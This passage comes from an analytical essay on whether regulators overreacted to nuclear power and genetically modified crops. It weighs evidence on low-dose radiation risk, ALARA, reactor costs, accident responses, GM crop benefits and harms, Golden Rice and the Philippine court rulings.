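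| Yearly American limit for a radiation worker | 5,000 | 1 in 400 |

Scientists agree that high doses of radiation cause cancer, but the effect of low doses is hard to detect statistically. David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, explains in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway, so researchers are looking for a very small increase over a large background rate.

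Suppose that a dose of 10,000 millirems raises a person's lifetime risk of cancer from 40% to 41%, roughly what the linear model implies once non-fatal cancers are included. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 38,000 exposed and 38,000 unexposed people for life. For 1,000 millirems they would need 3.8 million people in each group, and for 100 millirems about 380 million, more than the population of the United States. Even then, a slight difference in smoking between the groups could hide or imitate the effect.

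Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, reviewed the literature in 2025 and found that studies had generally not shown significant harm below 10,000 millirems when people received the dose slowly. The Health Physics Society, a professional body, uses a similar threshold. Both are probably right about the studies, but below about 10,000 millirems the studies include too few people to detect a small increase in risk, so the lack of observed harm is weak evidence that lower doses are harmless.

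Survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan provide better evidence against a straight-line relation between dose and cancer risk. Devanney's *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient* quotes recent analyses in which their risk rises more steeply at higher doses. A straight line fitted to the high doses would then exaggerate the risk at low ones, though perhaps not by much. If half the risk at 100,000 millirems came from a term proportional to the dose and half from a term proportional to its square, the line would overstate the risk at very low doses by a factor of two.

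Devanney, a fierce critic of the linear model, believes it is wrong by many orders of magnitude because cells repair damage that arrives slowly. He cites Karunagappally, an Indian district with high natural radiation, where people show no clear excess of cancer. But in INWORKS, a large study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, cancer deaths rose with the doses workers had built up over years. Devanney dismisses the study as circular. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, reviewed the question between 2015 and 2021 and kept the linear model.

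The dispute over the linear model matters less to the overreaction argument than either side tends to assume. According to the table, a million people living near a nuclear plant would suffer one extra cancer death every 20 years. At $10 million per statistical life, removing their entire dose would be worth at most $500,000 a year. Even if the linear model is correct, it justifies very little spending on doses this small, though critics blame it for wasteful spending.

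### As low as reasonably achievable

The waste is more likely to come from the rule built on the model. Under the ALARA principle ("as low as reasonably achievable"), a firm must keep trying to reduce doses even when they are already below the limits. The word "reasonably" should restrain the spending, but the rule sets no cost at which a firm may stop. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that the idea was fair but in practice forced companies into increasingly stringent measures. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the NRC now says that ALARA led to subjective enforcement and to spending that did not make anyone meaningfully safer.

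ALARA probably did not make reactors unaffordable, though. Other countries adopted it too, including some that built reactors far more cheaply than the United States. Many of the expensive American requirements of the 1970s were also meant to prevent accidents and had little to do with everyday doses. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables beneath the control room, new rules required better cable protection. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, accepts that such experience at least partly justifies the stricter standards.

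The linear model influences accident rules indirectly, because officials use it to estimate how many people a release of radiation would kill. If it overstates the danger of small doses, it also overstates the death toll of an accident that spreads small doses over millions of people.

### Rules that changed during construction

The argument is much stronger for construction. Utilities often began building before engineers had finished the design, and new requirements arrived during construction. In the worst cases, builders had to redo much of the work. An Energy Department cost database, last updated in 1988, listed the growing number of safety rules among the causes of rising costs, along with designers' hurried reactions to them, rework, rigid quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low worker morale.

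*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) uses this database to compare the costs of 61 items in a standard Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings on the site, caused 72% of the increase. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, cites a 1980 estimate that the quantities of materials in a plant had risen by only 25–50% since the early 1970s, far less than its cost. Plants became more expensive mainly because designing, supervising and checking them took many more hours of skilled work.

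Regulation could explain the hours spent on extra checking, but poor management can also waste hours. Surveys at the time found that craft workers were idle or held up for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of bad organisation. In one survey of six plants, workers attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing tools and materials, a problem that has little to do with safety rules.

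To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues looked closely at one structure, the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with the work. People sometimes quote this as the share of nuclear cost growth due to regulation, but it does not support that claim:

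- The direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987.
- About 80% of the increase came after 1987, when American utilities had long stopped ordering reactors. Much of it came from a new design whose steel shell was five times as thick.
- The 30% excludes design changes and falling productivity, and safety rules may have caused part of those as well.

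The true share for the plants of the 1970s could be well above or below 30%. Nobody has estimated how much of that share was excessive. The case for overreaction depends on that figure, because a rule that prevents a meltdown may be worth its cost.

Local opposition may also have raised costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Ordinary mismanagement should have affected both kinds of plant, so the difference is some evidence that protesters and sympathetic officials slowed construction, though the author calls it only suggestive.

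### Costs outside the United States

If American regulation was the main cause of rising construction costs, countries with different regulators should have avoided them. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They found that costs had risen sharply in the United States, risen much more mildly in many other countries, and fallen in a few places and periods. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

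Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected that conclusion. South Korea was the only country where costs had fallen in the modern era, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. The French figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Some of the early reactors that had become cheaper were small demonstration plants, whose costs are a poor guide to those of a plant ten times the size. Koomey and colleagues also objected to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction.

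These objections weaken the claim that costs hold steady elsewhere. They do less to weaken the claim that the American rise was exceptional, because adding €10 billion to a French total of €73 billion raises it by only 14%. It seems most likely that reactors became harder to build almost everywhere as they grew larger and more complicated, and that something made the problem much worse in the United States. Regulation may have been a cause, and so may the structure of the American industry, in which dozens of utilities each managed their own projects and many built only one or two plants.

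American nuclear plants became more expensive as builders gained experience, although manufacturing costs usually fall with experience. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked at 107 American plants and found that the overnight cost more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four most common designs, the first plant built was the cheapest.

### Interest, weak demand and cancelled orders

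The rival explanation for the American slowdown is mostly financial. A utility pays for a reactor years before the plant earns anything, so interest accumulates during construction. The table shows the total a utility owes on the day a plant opens if the overnight cost is 100 and the utility borrows it in equal yearly amounts.

| Interest rate | 6 years to build | 12 years to build |
|---|---|---|
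| 7% | 119 | 149 |
| 12% | 135 | 201 |

Slower building alone adds 30 to the cost and a higher interest rate alone adds 16, but together they add 82. The increase therefore can't be divided neatly between regulators who slowed construction and lenders who charged more. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. At those shares, a plant begun in the mid-1970s would have cost its owner 86% more than one begun in the mid-1960s with the same overnight cost.

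Electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. They had ordered reactors on the assumption that it would keep growing by about 7% a year, which doubles consumption every decade, but growth fell sharply after the 1973 oil shock. In 1974 utilities began to postpone and cancel projects, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

By the time of the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, utilities had already made 40% of all American reactor cancellations, according to Koomey and colleagues. Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus's own summary of the 2016 study, says the United States stopped building because the accident raised the cost of plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet. The accident did raise those costs, and Koomey and colleagues agree that stricter rules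 were one reason. But the accident cannot explain why the last reactor orders that weren't later cancelled came five years before it.

Safety rules were also multiplying before 1979, so the timing does not rule out regulation as a cause. A utility that cancelled a reactor in 1976 may have done so because it no longer needed the power, because borrowing was expensive, or because it could not tell what the NRC would require by the time the plant was finished. Most probably it had a mixture of these reasons. Weak demand is the hardest of them to blame on overreaction, because a country that needs less electricity will build fewer power stations even if its rules are relaxed.

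### Estimates of the deaths

Burning coal and gas releases fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. Researchers have used four different methods to estimate how many lives nuclear power saves.

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated how many deaths nuclear power had already prevented. They took the electricity that reactors had generated since the 1970s, assumed that fossil fuels, mainly coal, would have supplied it instead, and multiplied by the deaths that each unit of fossil electricity causes. They concluded that nuclear power had saved many times more people than it had killed. Their weakest assumption is that European death rates per unit of electricity apply worldwide, even though power plants and the number of people living downwind vary. The estimate also covers only reactors that were built, not how many more a country would have built under looser rules.

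Germany provides better evidence because its government closed working reactors. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany shut ten of its seventeen reactors by 2017 and the rest by 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to predict what each plant would have generated had the reactors stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, which World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* (2020) puts at about 1,100 a year.

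In the journal version of the study (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), the estimate had fallen to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. A change that large between drafts shows how much the estimate depends on the modelling. The weakest assumption is probably that the rest of the power system would have developed in the same way without the closures. If the phase-out led Germany to build wind and solar power faster than it otherwise would have, the true loss was smaller.

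Japan closed its reactors too, and had to import expensive fuel. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts, depending on how much nuclear power each had used. People in regions with bigger price rises used less electricity, and more of them died in cold weather. The three economists concluded that higher electricity prices caused more deaths than the accident had. Their conclusion assumes that nothing except prices changed differently between the regions, which is hard to guarantee in a country that was recovering from a tsunami and whose government was pressing people to save power.

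The largest estimate of the harm comes from Makarin and colleagues, who studied how the 1986 Chernobyl disaster affected reactor building in 34 countries. After the disaster, each country added on average 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year, with the sharpest fall in democracies. They used satellite data on pollution around reactors from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how much cleaner the air would otherwise have been, and estimated that 318 million years of life were lost worldwide. They call the draft preliminary, warn readers not to take the figure literally, and do not subtract the harm from accidents that the unbuilt reactors might have had.

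That warning is justified. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports that the calculation assumes nearly 400 extra plants, the number the world would have built if the earlier trend had continued. That is about 800,000 years of life saved per plant. The German study provides a check. If closing ten reactors led to 1,100 deaths a year, and each victim lost about ten years of life, one reactor running for 40 years would save about 44,000 years of life, roughly an eighteenth as much. Coal plants in poorer countries are dirtier than German ones, but the slowdown happened mostly in rich democracies, so this cannot account for the whole gap.

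The assumed trend is also doubtful. A reactor that opened in 1985 had been ordered a decade or more earlier. American utilities had cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, so the number of American reactors was bound to level off around 1990 whatever happened at Chernobyl. The draft attributes 141 million of the 318 million lost years to the United States, and most of these probably resulted from decisions made before the disaster.

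Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel companies gave about 40% more in campaign contributions, relative to other firms, in the election cycle of the disaster, and that members of Congress who received more of their money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. They also found that British members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches but did not speak more about health or clean air. Public fear seems to have given nuclear power's competitors an opportunity, and some people expect the same to happen after a serious AI accident. With fewer new reactors, utilities also kept old ones running longer, and old reactors have more reported accidents.

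### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted, but its containment building held and very little radiation escaped. Researchers have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The harm came from the cleanup, which cost about $1 billion, and from the accident's effect on the rest of the industry.

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, operators made serious mistakes running a badly designed reactor that had no proper containment building. The reactor exploded and released radioactive material for about nine days. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and the affected governments projected that up to 4,000 of the people who received the highest doses could eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation.

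That projection extends the known risk to lower doses, so much of the 4,000 depends on the linear model being right. If it is, the small doses received by hundreds of millions of other Europeans should also be counted, which pushes the total well above 4,000. Either way, air pollution would kill more people within a few decades if a country the size of Germany kept replacing reactors with coal.

Besides causing deaths, the Chernobyl accident required the evacuation of 3,110 square kilometres, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. The emergency response and later cleanup involved more than 500,000 people and cost about $68 billion in 2019 dollars. Belarus was still spending 22% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991.

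Fukushima is harder to assess because the response did most of the harm. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the plant's power, three reactors melted down, and the authorities evacuated about 154,000 people. The blog heltaher gives a total of about 2,202 deaths, nearly all from the evacuation, which hurriedly moved frail and elderly patients out of hospitals and care homes. The figure is approximate because Japanese officials reach such totals by judging families' claims one at a time, and some of the dead may have been fleeing the tsunami's destruction rather than the radiation. A United Nations scientific committee expects no observable rise in cancer from the radiation.

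Waddington and colleagues (2017) compared the life expectancy that people gained by avoiding radiation with the cost of relocating them. They concluded that Soviet authorities had relocated several times too many people after Chernobyl, and that the radiation at Fukushima hardly justified relocating anyone. Their method uses doses that scientists worked out afterwards. During the first days at Fukushima, nobody knew how much more radiation the reactors would release, so moving people away for a week or two was reasonable even if keeping them away for years was not. The deaths from the long displacement resulted from overreaction, though people usually attribute them to the nuclear accident.

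These accidents allow a rough test of the German decision against the threshold formula. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years and had suffered two severe accidents, or one every 7,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have had about a 0.14% chance of a severe accident each year. If an accident costs €200 billion, about the official estimate for Fukushima, closing them avoided an expected loss of roughly €0.3 billion a year. That is a tenth of the lowest estimate of what the closures cost. For the closures to break even, German reactors would have to have been ten times as dangerous as the world average, which few engineers would accept.

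Germany's closure of working reactors fits the label of overreaction quite well. Germany had already paid for the plants, so the arguments over construction costs do not apply, and officials had the evidence on coal pollution at the time. The American slowdown of the 1970s fits less well, because financial trouble and weak demand would have stopped many projects under any rules. Hansen and Tickner decline to add nuclear power to their four genuine false positives.

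Part of the American loss may also come from too little regulation of coal. The published German estimate implies that each closed reactor had been saving society between €0.3 billion and €0.8 billion a year, mostly by preventing deaths. Utilities deciding what to build received none of that benefit. If coal plants had paid for the deaths they caused, reactors might have been cheaper than coal even at their inflated prices.

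### The American reform of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* notes that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, and that it has authorised only a fraction of that number since. This is true, but the NRC can only authorise what utilities apply to build. The State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) summarises the main requirements, including deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and a year for decisions on whether old ones may keep operating, staff cuts, and a fast route for small reactors. The order also asserts that no-threshold models "lack sound scientific basis".

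The NRC did not accept that. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the radiation rule the agency proposed on 15 July 2026 kept the linear model, because the agency had found no scientific support for a dose below which radiation is certainly safe. The rule would instead drop ALARA, so firms would no longer have to reduce every dose as far as was reasonable, but they would have to take stronger precautions as workers' expected doses approached the limits. The limits would stay at 5,000 millirems a year for workers and 100 for the public, although the Idaho laboratory had suggested 500 for the public.

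Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compares ALARA to a rule that drivers must obey a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and also drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. The comparison is fair about the ambiguity but works less well for the risk. By the NRC's own model, a worker who received the limit of 5,000 millirems every year for 40 years would have about a 10% extra chance of dying of cancer. Most workers receive far less, partly because of ALARA. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, argues that without ALARA companies would lose the incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers and the public. The NRC expects industry habits and its remaining standards to hold doses down.

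Other objections concern trust. The anti-nuclear group NIRS points out that Congress overturned two earlier attempts, in 1986 and 1990, to declare some doses too small to regulate. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports new reactors, wrote in February 2026 that any change should follow the best science, keep the public's confidence and preserve the country's reputation for nuclear safety. Advocates of nuclear power have good reason to worry about public trust, because opinion turned quickly after past accidents.

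Nobody can yet tell whether looser rules lead to more building. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect early in 2027. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, and that Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors but faster work on small new ones.

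An earlier reform gives some reason for doubt. From 1989 the NRC offered a single licence to build and run a plant, so that regulators would settle most safety questions before construction began. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to use it. They were estimated to cost $14 billion and ended up costing more than $30 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and a sister project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. Builders there struggled with new prefabricated modules and had too few trained workers, problems that the proposed radiation rule would do little to fix.

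If American utilities order more reactors in the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much the reform contributed. Slowing growth in electricity demand was one of the main reasons utilities cancelled reactors in the 1970s, and data centres are now driving demand up while the rules are being loosened.

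## Genetically modified crops: the cost of bans and slow approvals

Genetically modified (GM) crops are a favourite example of overreaction because farmers have grown them commercially for about thirty years without a disaster comparable to Chernobyl in nuclear power. Bans and slow approvals have probably done considerable harm to poor countries. That general conclusion is much more reliable than the best-known estimate of the harm, which is that India lost 1.4 million years of life for want of Golden Rice.

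### What genetic modification changes

Breeders have always changed plants' genes by crossing them, and since the mid-twentieth century they have also irradiated seeds and kept the useful mutants. Genetic modification means inserting chosen genes, often from another species.

Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium. The gene lets the plant make a protein that kills certain caterpillars by binding to receptors in their guts. Mammals lack those receptors and digest the protein. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) attributes this explanation to a former dean of public health, who spoke at a workshop for Philippine judges. ISAAA promotes GM crops, but this point is not seriously disputed.

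Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, which blocks an enzyme that plants need to grow. The modified crop has a bacterial version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

Golden Rice is meant to help the people who eat it by providing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary rice plants make beta-carotene, but not in the grain. According to *From potential to progress* (2023), a page from the Genetic Literacy Project, which favours GM crops, the inventors used genes from maize and a soil bacterium to produce it in the grain, and gave the technology away for humanitarian use.

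### Regulating the plant or the method

American agencies decided in 1986 that existing laws were enough for GM crops, reasoning that regulation should depend on the plant rather than how the breeder made it. The Department of Agriculture considers whether the plant could become a pest, the EPA treats a built-in insecticide as a pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration invites developers to consult it about food safety. But for decades the Department of Agriculture mostly reviewed plants whose developers had used DNA from a plant pest, so its oversight depended partly on the method used.

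The European Union (EU) regulates crops according to the process used to alter them. A plant altered by genetic engineering needs a full risk assessment and a political vote, followed by labelling and tracing through the food chain. Plants altered by irradiation are exempt from these requirements, although irradiation causes random mutations. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules also cover newer gene-edited plants, in which a scientist may change only a single letter of DNA.

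Regulating by process has one advantage. When a technique is new, nobody knows which of its products will cause trouble, so regulators can use the technique as a simple way to identify products that need checking. That method becomes less useful as experience with the technique builds up.

### The European moratorium

European governments approved a few GM crops in the 1990s, then stopped in October 1998 without passing a law to ban approvals. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing, and other governments went along with them.

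The timing owed a lot to an underreaction in another field. British ministers had spent years telling people that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe, and in 1996 they admitted that the disease had probably infected humans. When officials then vouched for GM food, many Europeans saw no reason to believe them. Consumers also had almost nothing to gain, since the first GM crops mainly saved farmers money.

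The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Its panel found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay, but did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. The moratorium had already formally ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a GM sweetcorn for import, but approvals to grow GM crops remained almost impossible to get.

### How an application stalls

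Maize 1507 is a variety that resists insects and tolerates a herbicide. Its developer, the American seed company Pioneer, applied to sell the seed to European farmers.

| Stage | What happened to maize 1507 |
|---|---|
| The company applies through one member country | Pioneer applied in Spain in 2001 |
| The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk | It gave a favourable opinion in 2005 and later confirmed it |
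| A committee of national officials votes | In 2009 neither side reached the required majority |
| Ministers vote | In February 2014, 19 countries opposed approval, 5 supported it and 4 abstained |
| The European Commission decides if ministers cannot | It has not authorised the maize for planting |

The 19 countries that opposed the maize fell short of the majority needed to reject it, because votes were weighted by population and Germany was among the countries that abstained. The Commission was then supposed to approve it. An EU court had already ruled in 2013 that the Commission had broken the law by delaying, but the Commission did not want to overrule 19 governments. The scientific assessment took about four years, and the political stages have taken more than twenty.

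Approvals for import move faster than approvals for cultivation, because the Commission usually grants them after a deadlocked vote. Europe therefore feeds its livestock large quantities of GM soya that European farmers may not grow. In 2015 the EU let each member state ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, and more than half did. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, is still grown commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain.

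### The effect on poorer countries

Europe could do without GM crops because it had rich farmers, plentiful food and other ways to control pests. Poorer countries had more to gain from the crops and less capacity to assess them, and many followed Europe in restricting them.

During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize that might contain GM grain. Its government doubted that the food was safe and feared that farmers would plant the grain, contaminate local maize and lose European customers. Neighbouring countries accepted the maize once it had been milled, which meant it could not be planted, but Zambia refused milled maize too. Aid agencies brought in other food, and there seems to be no reliable count of deaths caused by the refusal.

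The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European aid donors, campaign groups and a United Nations programme had persuaded African governments to copy European rules. For years South Africa was the only country on the continent that grew GM crops commercially. Paarlberg probably gives too little weight to African governments' own reasons, such as worries about foreign companies owning the seed. But weak evidence sometimes had a large effect. Kenya banned GM imports in 2012, weeks after a French study reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban lasted until 2022.

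### Evidence on the benefits

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that, on average, farmers who adopted GM crops used 37% less chemical pesticide, harvested 22% more and earned 68% more profit. The gains were larger for insect-resistant crops than for herbicide-tolerant ones, and larger in developing countries than in rich ones.

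Most of those studies compare farmers who chose GM seed with farmers who did not, and the first to adopt are often better farmers. Suppose adopters would have harvested 10% more than their neighbours even with the same seed. A measured gap of 22% would then mean a true effect of about 11% (1.22/1.10). Many of the studies tried to correct for this, with varying success. The same bias may affect surveys in the Philippines, where ISAAA reports that insect-resistant maize raised productivity by an average of 30% in four provinces, although the seed cost about twice as much.

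Moth larvae tunnel into the fruit of aubergine (eggplant), and farmers in South Asia spray heavily against them. Genetic Literacy Project's *Insect-resistant Bt eggplant recently approved in the Philippines could triple farmers' incomes* (2023) quotes a former science secretary who put losses at up to 50–75% of the crop. Akhter Ahmed, John Hoddinott and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial with 1,200 farmers in 200 Bangladeshi villages. Villages chosen at random received Bt aubergine, and the rest received the same variety without the Bt gene, so any difference came from the gene. Bt farmers harvested about 50% more and used over a third less pesticide. Those who already had symptoms consistent with pesticide poisoning also reported fewer of them.

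This is the best single piece of evidence that banning an insect-resistant crop does harm, but it covers one crop over one season, with farmers who received help, and before the moth had time to evolve resistance.

In *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2023), Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender estimated the effect of bans by simultaneously comparing years before and after GM seed became available, crops with and without GM versions, and countries that allow GM crops and countries that ban them. This keeps general improvements in a country's farming, which affect all its crops, from distorting the result. They found that without GM crops the world would have needed 3.4% more cropland to produce what it did in 2019, and that bans had held the worldwide gain to a third of its potential. If land savings grow in proportion, universal permission would have saved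 about 10%, so the bans kept the world from saving nearly 7% of its cropland. Poor countries would gain the most from lifting the bans.

The "potential" is less certain, because it assumes that countries with bans would do as well as similar countries without them. Some would lack seed adapted to their climate, or the credit to buy it. Hansen and Wingender also measured harvests without subtracting environmental harm.

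### Evidence on the harm

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that approved GM foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The committee examined animal feeding studies and the chemical make-up of the crops. It also compared long-term disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no pattern in cancer, diabetes or other illnesses that matched the difference in diet.

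This evidence makes a large danger from GM food very unlikely, but comparing whole populations can't detect a small effect. The committee also found less benefit to American yields than enthusiasts had hoped. Yields of maize, cotton and soya had been rising before GM seed arrived, and national figures showed no sign that they rose faster afterwards. That fits with the larger gains elsewhere, since American farmers already controlled most of the insects by spraying.

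The clearest harm from genetically modified crops comes from how farmers use them. When many farmers spray their fields with the same herbicide every year, the few weeds that can survive it multiply. Palmer amaranth, a weed that can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds per plant, now resists glyphosate across much of the American South and Midwest. Seed companies responded with crops that tolerate a second herbicide, such as dicamba. In hot weather dicamba can evaporate from the leaves and drift onto neighbouring farms, and in 2017 it damaged millions of acres of soya that lacked the tolerance gene. In 2020 and 2024, federal courts cancelled approvals for spraying it on growing crops.

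Insects evolve resistance as well, but farmers can slow it by planting a "refuge" of ordinary crops near the Bt ones. Suppose one moth in a million carries the two copies of a gene needed to survive on Bt plants, and farmers leave 5% of the land as refuge. Of a million moths, about one survives on the Bt plants and 50,000 in the refuge. The resistant moth almost certainly mates with an ordinary one, and their offspring carry only one copy and die on the Bt plants. Without the refuge, the few resistant moths would mate with each other, and all their offspring would be resistant.

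American farmers fought the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, by combining Bt cotton with releases of sterile moths and refuges of non-Bt cotton, which slow the evolution of resistance. The government declared the insect eradicated from the country's cotton in 2018. In India, few farmers planted refuges, and the insect became resistant to both of the Bt proteins in use.

The American system is weak on resistance and drift. An agency that reviews one product at a time can find each one safe and still miss what happens when most of a region's farmers plant the same one. American regulators probably underreacted to these problems. But a ban on all GM crops is a poor remedy, because weeds also evolve resistance to herbicides on conventional farms, and rules on spraying and refuges would address resistance and drift directly.

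### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the usual test case because its benefits would go to poor children. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* cites WHO's figure that vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within twelve months. The figure dates from before supplements reached most at-risk countries, so it is probably too high now.

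In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) modelled India's delay in approving Golden Rice by treating the government as an investor deciding when to approve it. Approval would bring health benefits, which they took from earlier research on the burden of vitamin A deficiency, but it might also bring irreversible costs, which gave waiting some value. They calculated that if the government thought waiting was better than approving, it must have put those costs at $199 million a year or more. They also estimated that about 1.4 million years of life were lost over a decade because of the delay.

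Both figures assume that the rice was ready for India to approve from the early 2000s. The $199 million figure also assumes that the government chose to delay. If the rice was not ready, the delay is not evidence of what the government feared or how powerful the rice's opponents were.

In *Disembedding grain*, Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued that Golden Rice was not ready for release, and found little support for the claim that opponents of GM crops were responsible for the delay. The version published in 2000 contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one followed only in 2005. Breeders then had to move the new genes into varieties that Asian farmers grow. In field trials in the Philippines, the first candidate yielded less than local rice, so the International Rice Research Institute had to switch to another. People often blame the delay on activists who destroyed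 a trial plot in 2013, but that plot was only one of several sites, and the yield problem would have remained without the attack.

Defenders of the rice, including its co-inventor Ingo Potrykus and the writer Ed Regis, reply that regulation slowed the science. An approval file covers a single insertion of the genes and is very expensive to compile, so developers had to choose one insertion early instead of testing many in fields. Strict limits on outdoor trials made it harder to discover that they had chosen badly. This is plausible, and the rice could have been both unready and held up by regulators. But nobody has shown how many of the lost years regulation accounts for, and low yield is an ordinary plant-breeding problem.

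The 1.4 million figure is therefore not a sound measure of the harm regulators caused in India. A fairer count would start in 2017, when breeders had a usable rice and applied to release it in the Philippines and Bangladesh. Bangladesh's regulators then left the application undecided for years. Even that count would need evidence that eating the rice reduces deficiency across a whole community, which no trial has yet tested.

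### The Philippine court rulings

In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting. Genetic Literacy Project reports that the first harvest, from 17 sites in late 2022, yielded more than 100 tons, and that officials hoped the rice would eventually make up 10% of national output. Bt aubergine received its permit in October 2022. That month, a farmers' network called MASIPAG, Greenpeace and twelve other petitioners asked the Supreme Court to stop both crops. The court sent the case to the Court of Appeals for a hearing.

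Philippine courts had already stopped field trials of Bt aubergine in 2013, and in December 2015 the Supreme Court banned the trials permanently and froze all new applications for GM crops. Seven months later it reversed itself because the trials had already ended and the rules had changed, and said that a ruling on the merits would have needlessly held up research.

On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both crops. Justice Ong (2024), who wrote the judgment, gave three main reasons. First, scientists disagreed about the risks, which created a potentially grave threat. Second, the agencies had issued permits without adequate monitoring, and officials' testimony showed that they did no independent monitoring. Third, the crops would spread across the country with no way to track them, under permits that never expired.

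The complaint about monitoring was sound, and the court ordered the agencies to start monitoring. The first reason is much weaker. The judges treated a lack of full scientific certainty as enough reason for a ban, which goes well beyond the *Rio Declaration* and is close to the super-strong form of the precautionary principle. They did not mention vitamin A deficiency or the insecticide that farmers spray on ordinary aubergines in any of their three reasons. The order also stops the planting that monitors would need to observe, although the developers can resume if the agencies submit proof of safety and legal compliance.

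The April judgment had also frozen applications and imports for every other GM crop. According to the Inquirer's newspaper report *CA*, the petitioners themselves asked the Court of Appeals to reconsider, because the country's animal feed depends on imported GM maize and soya. On 15 August 2024 the court limited the ban to the two crops.

The Philippine Rice Research Institute, PhilRice, has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) cites a US Department of Agriculture report saying that in December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case and the ban was in force. Meanwhile, farmers were growing GM maize on 741,000 hectares. In April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, according to ISAAA. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc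 enriched rice* reports that MASIPAG wants that approval suspended too. The group argues that poverty causes malnutrition and that better wages and farming would do more than a new seed.

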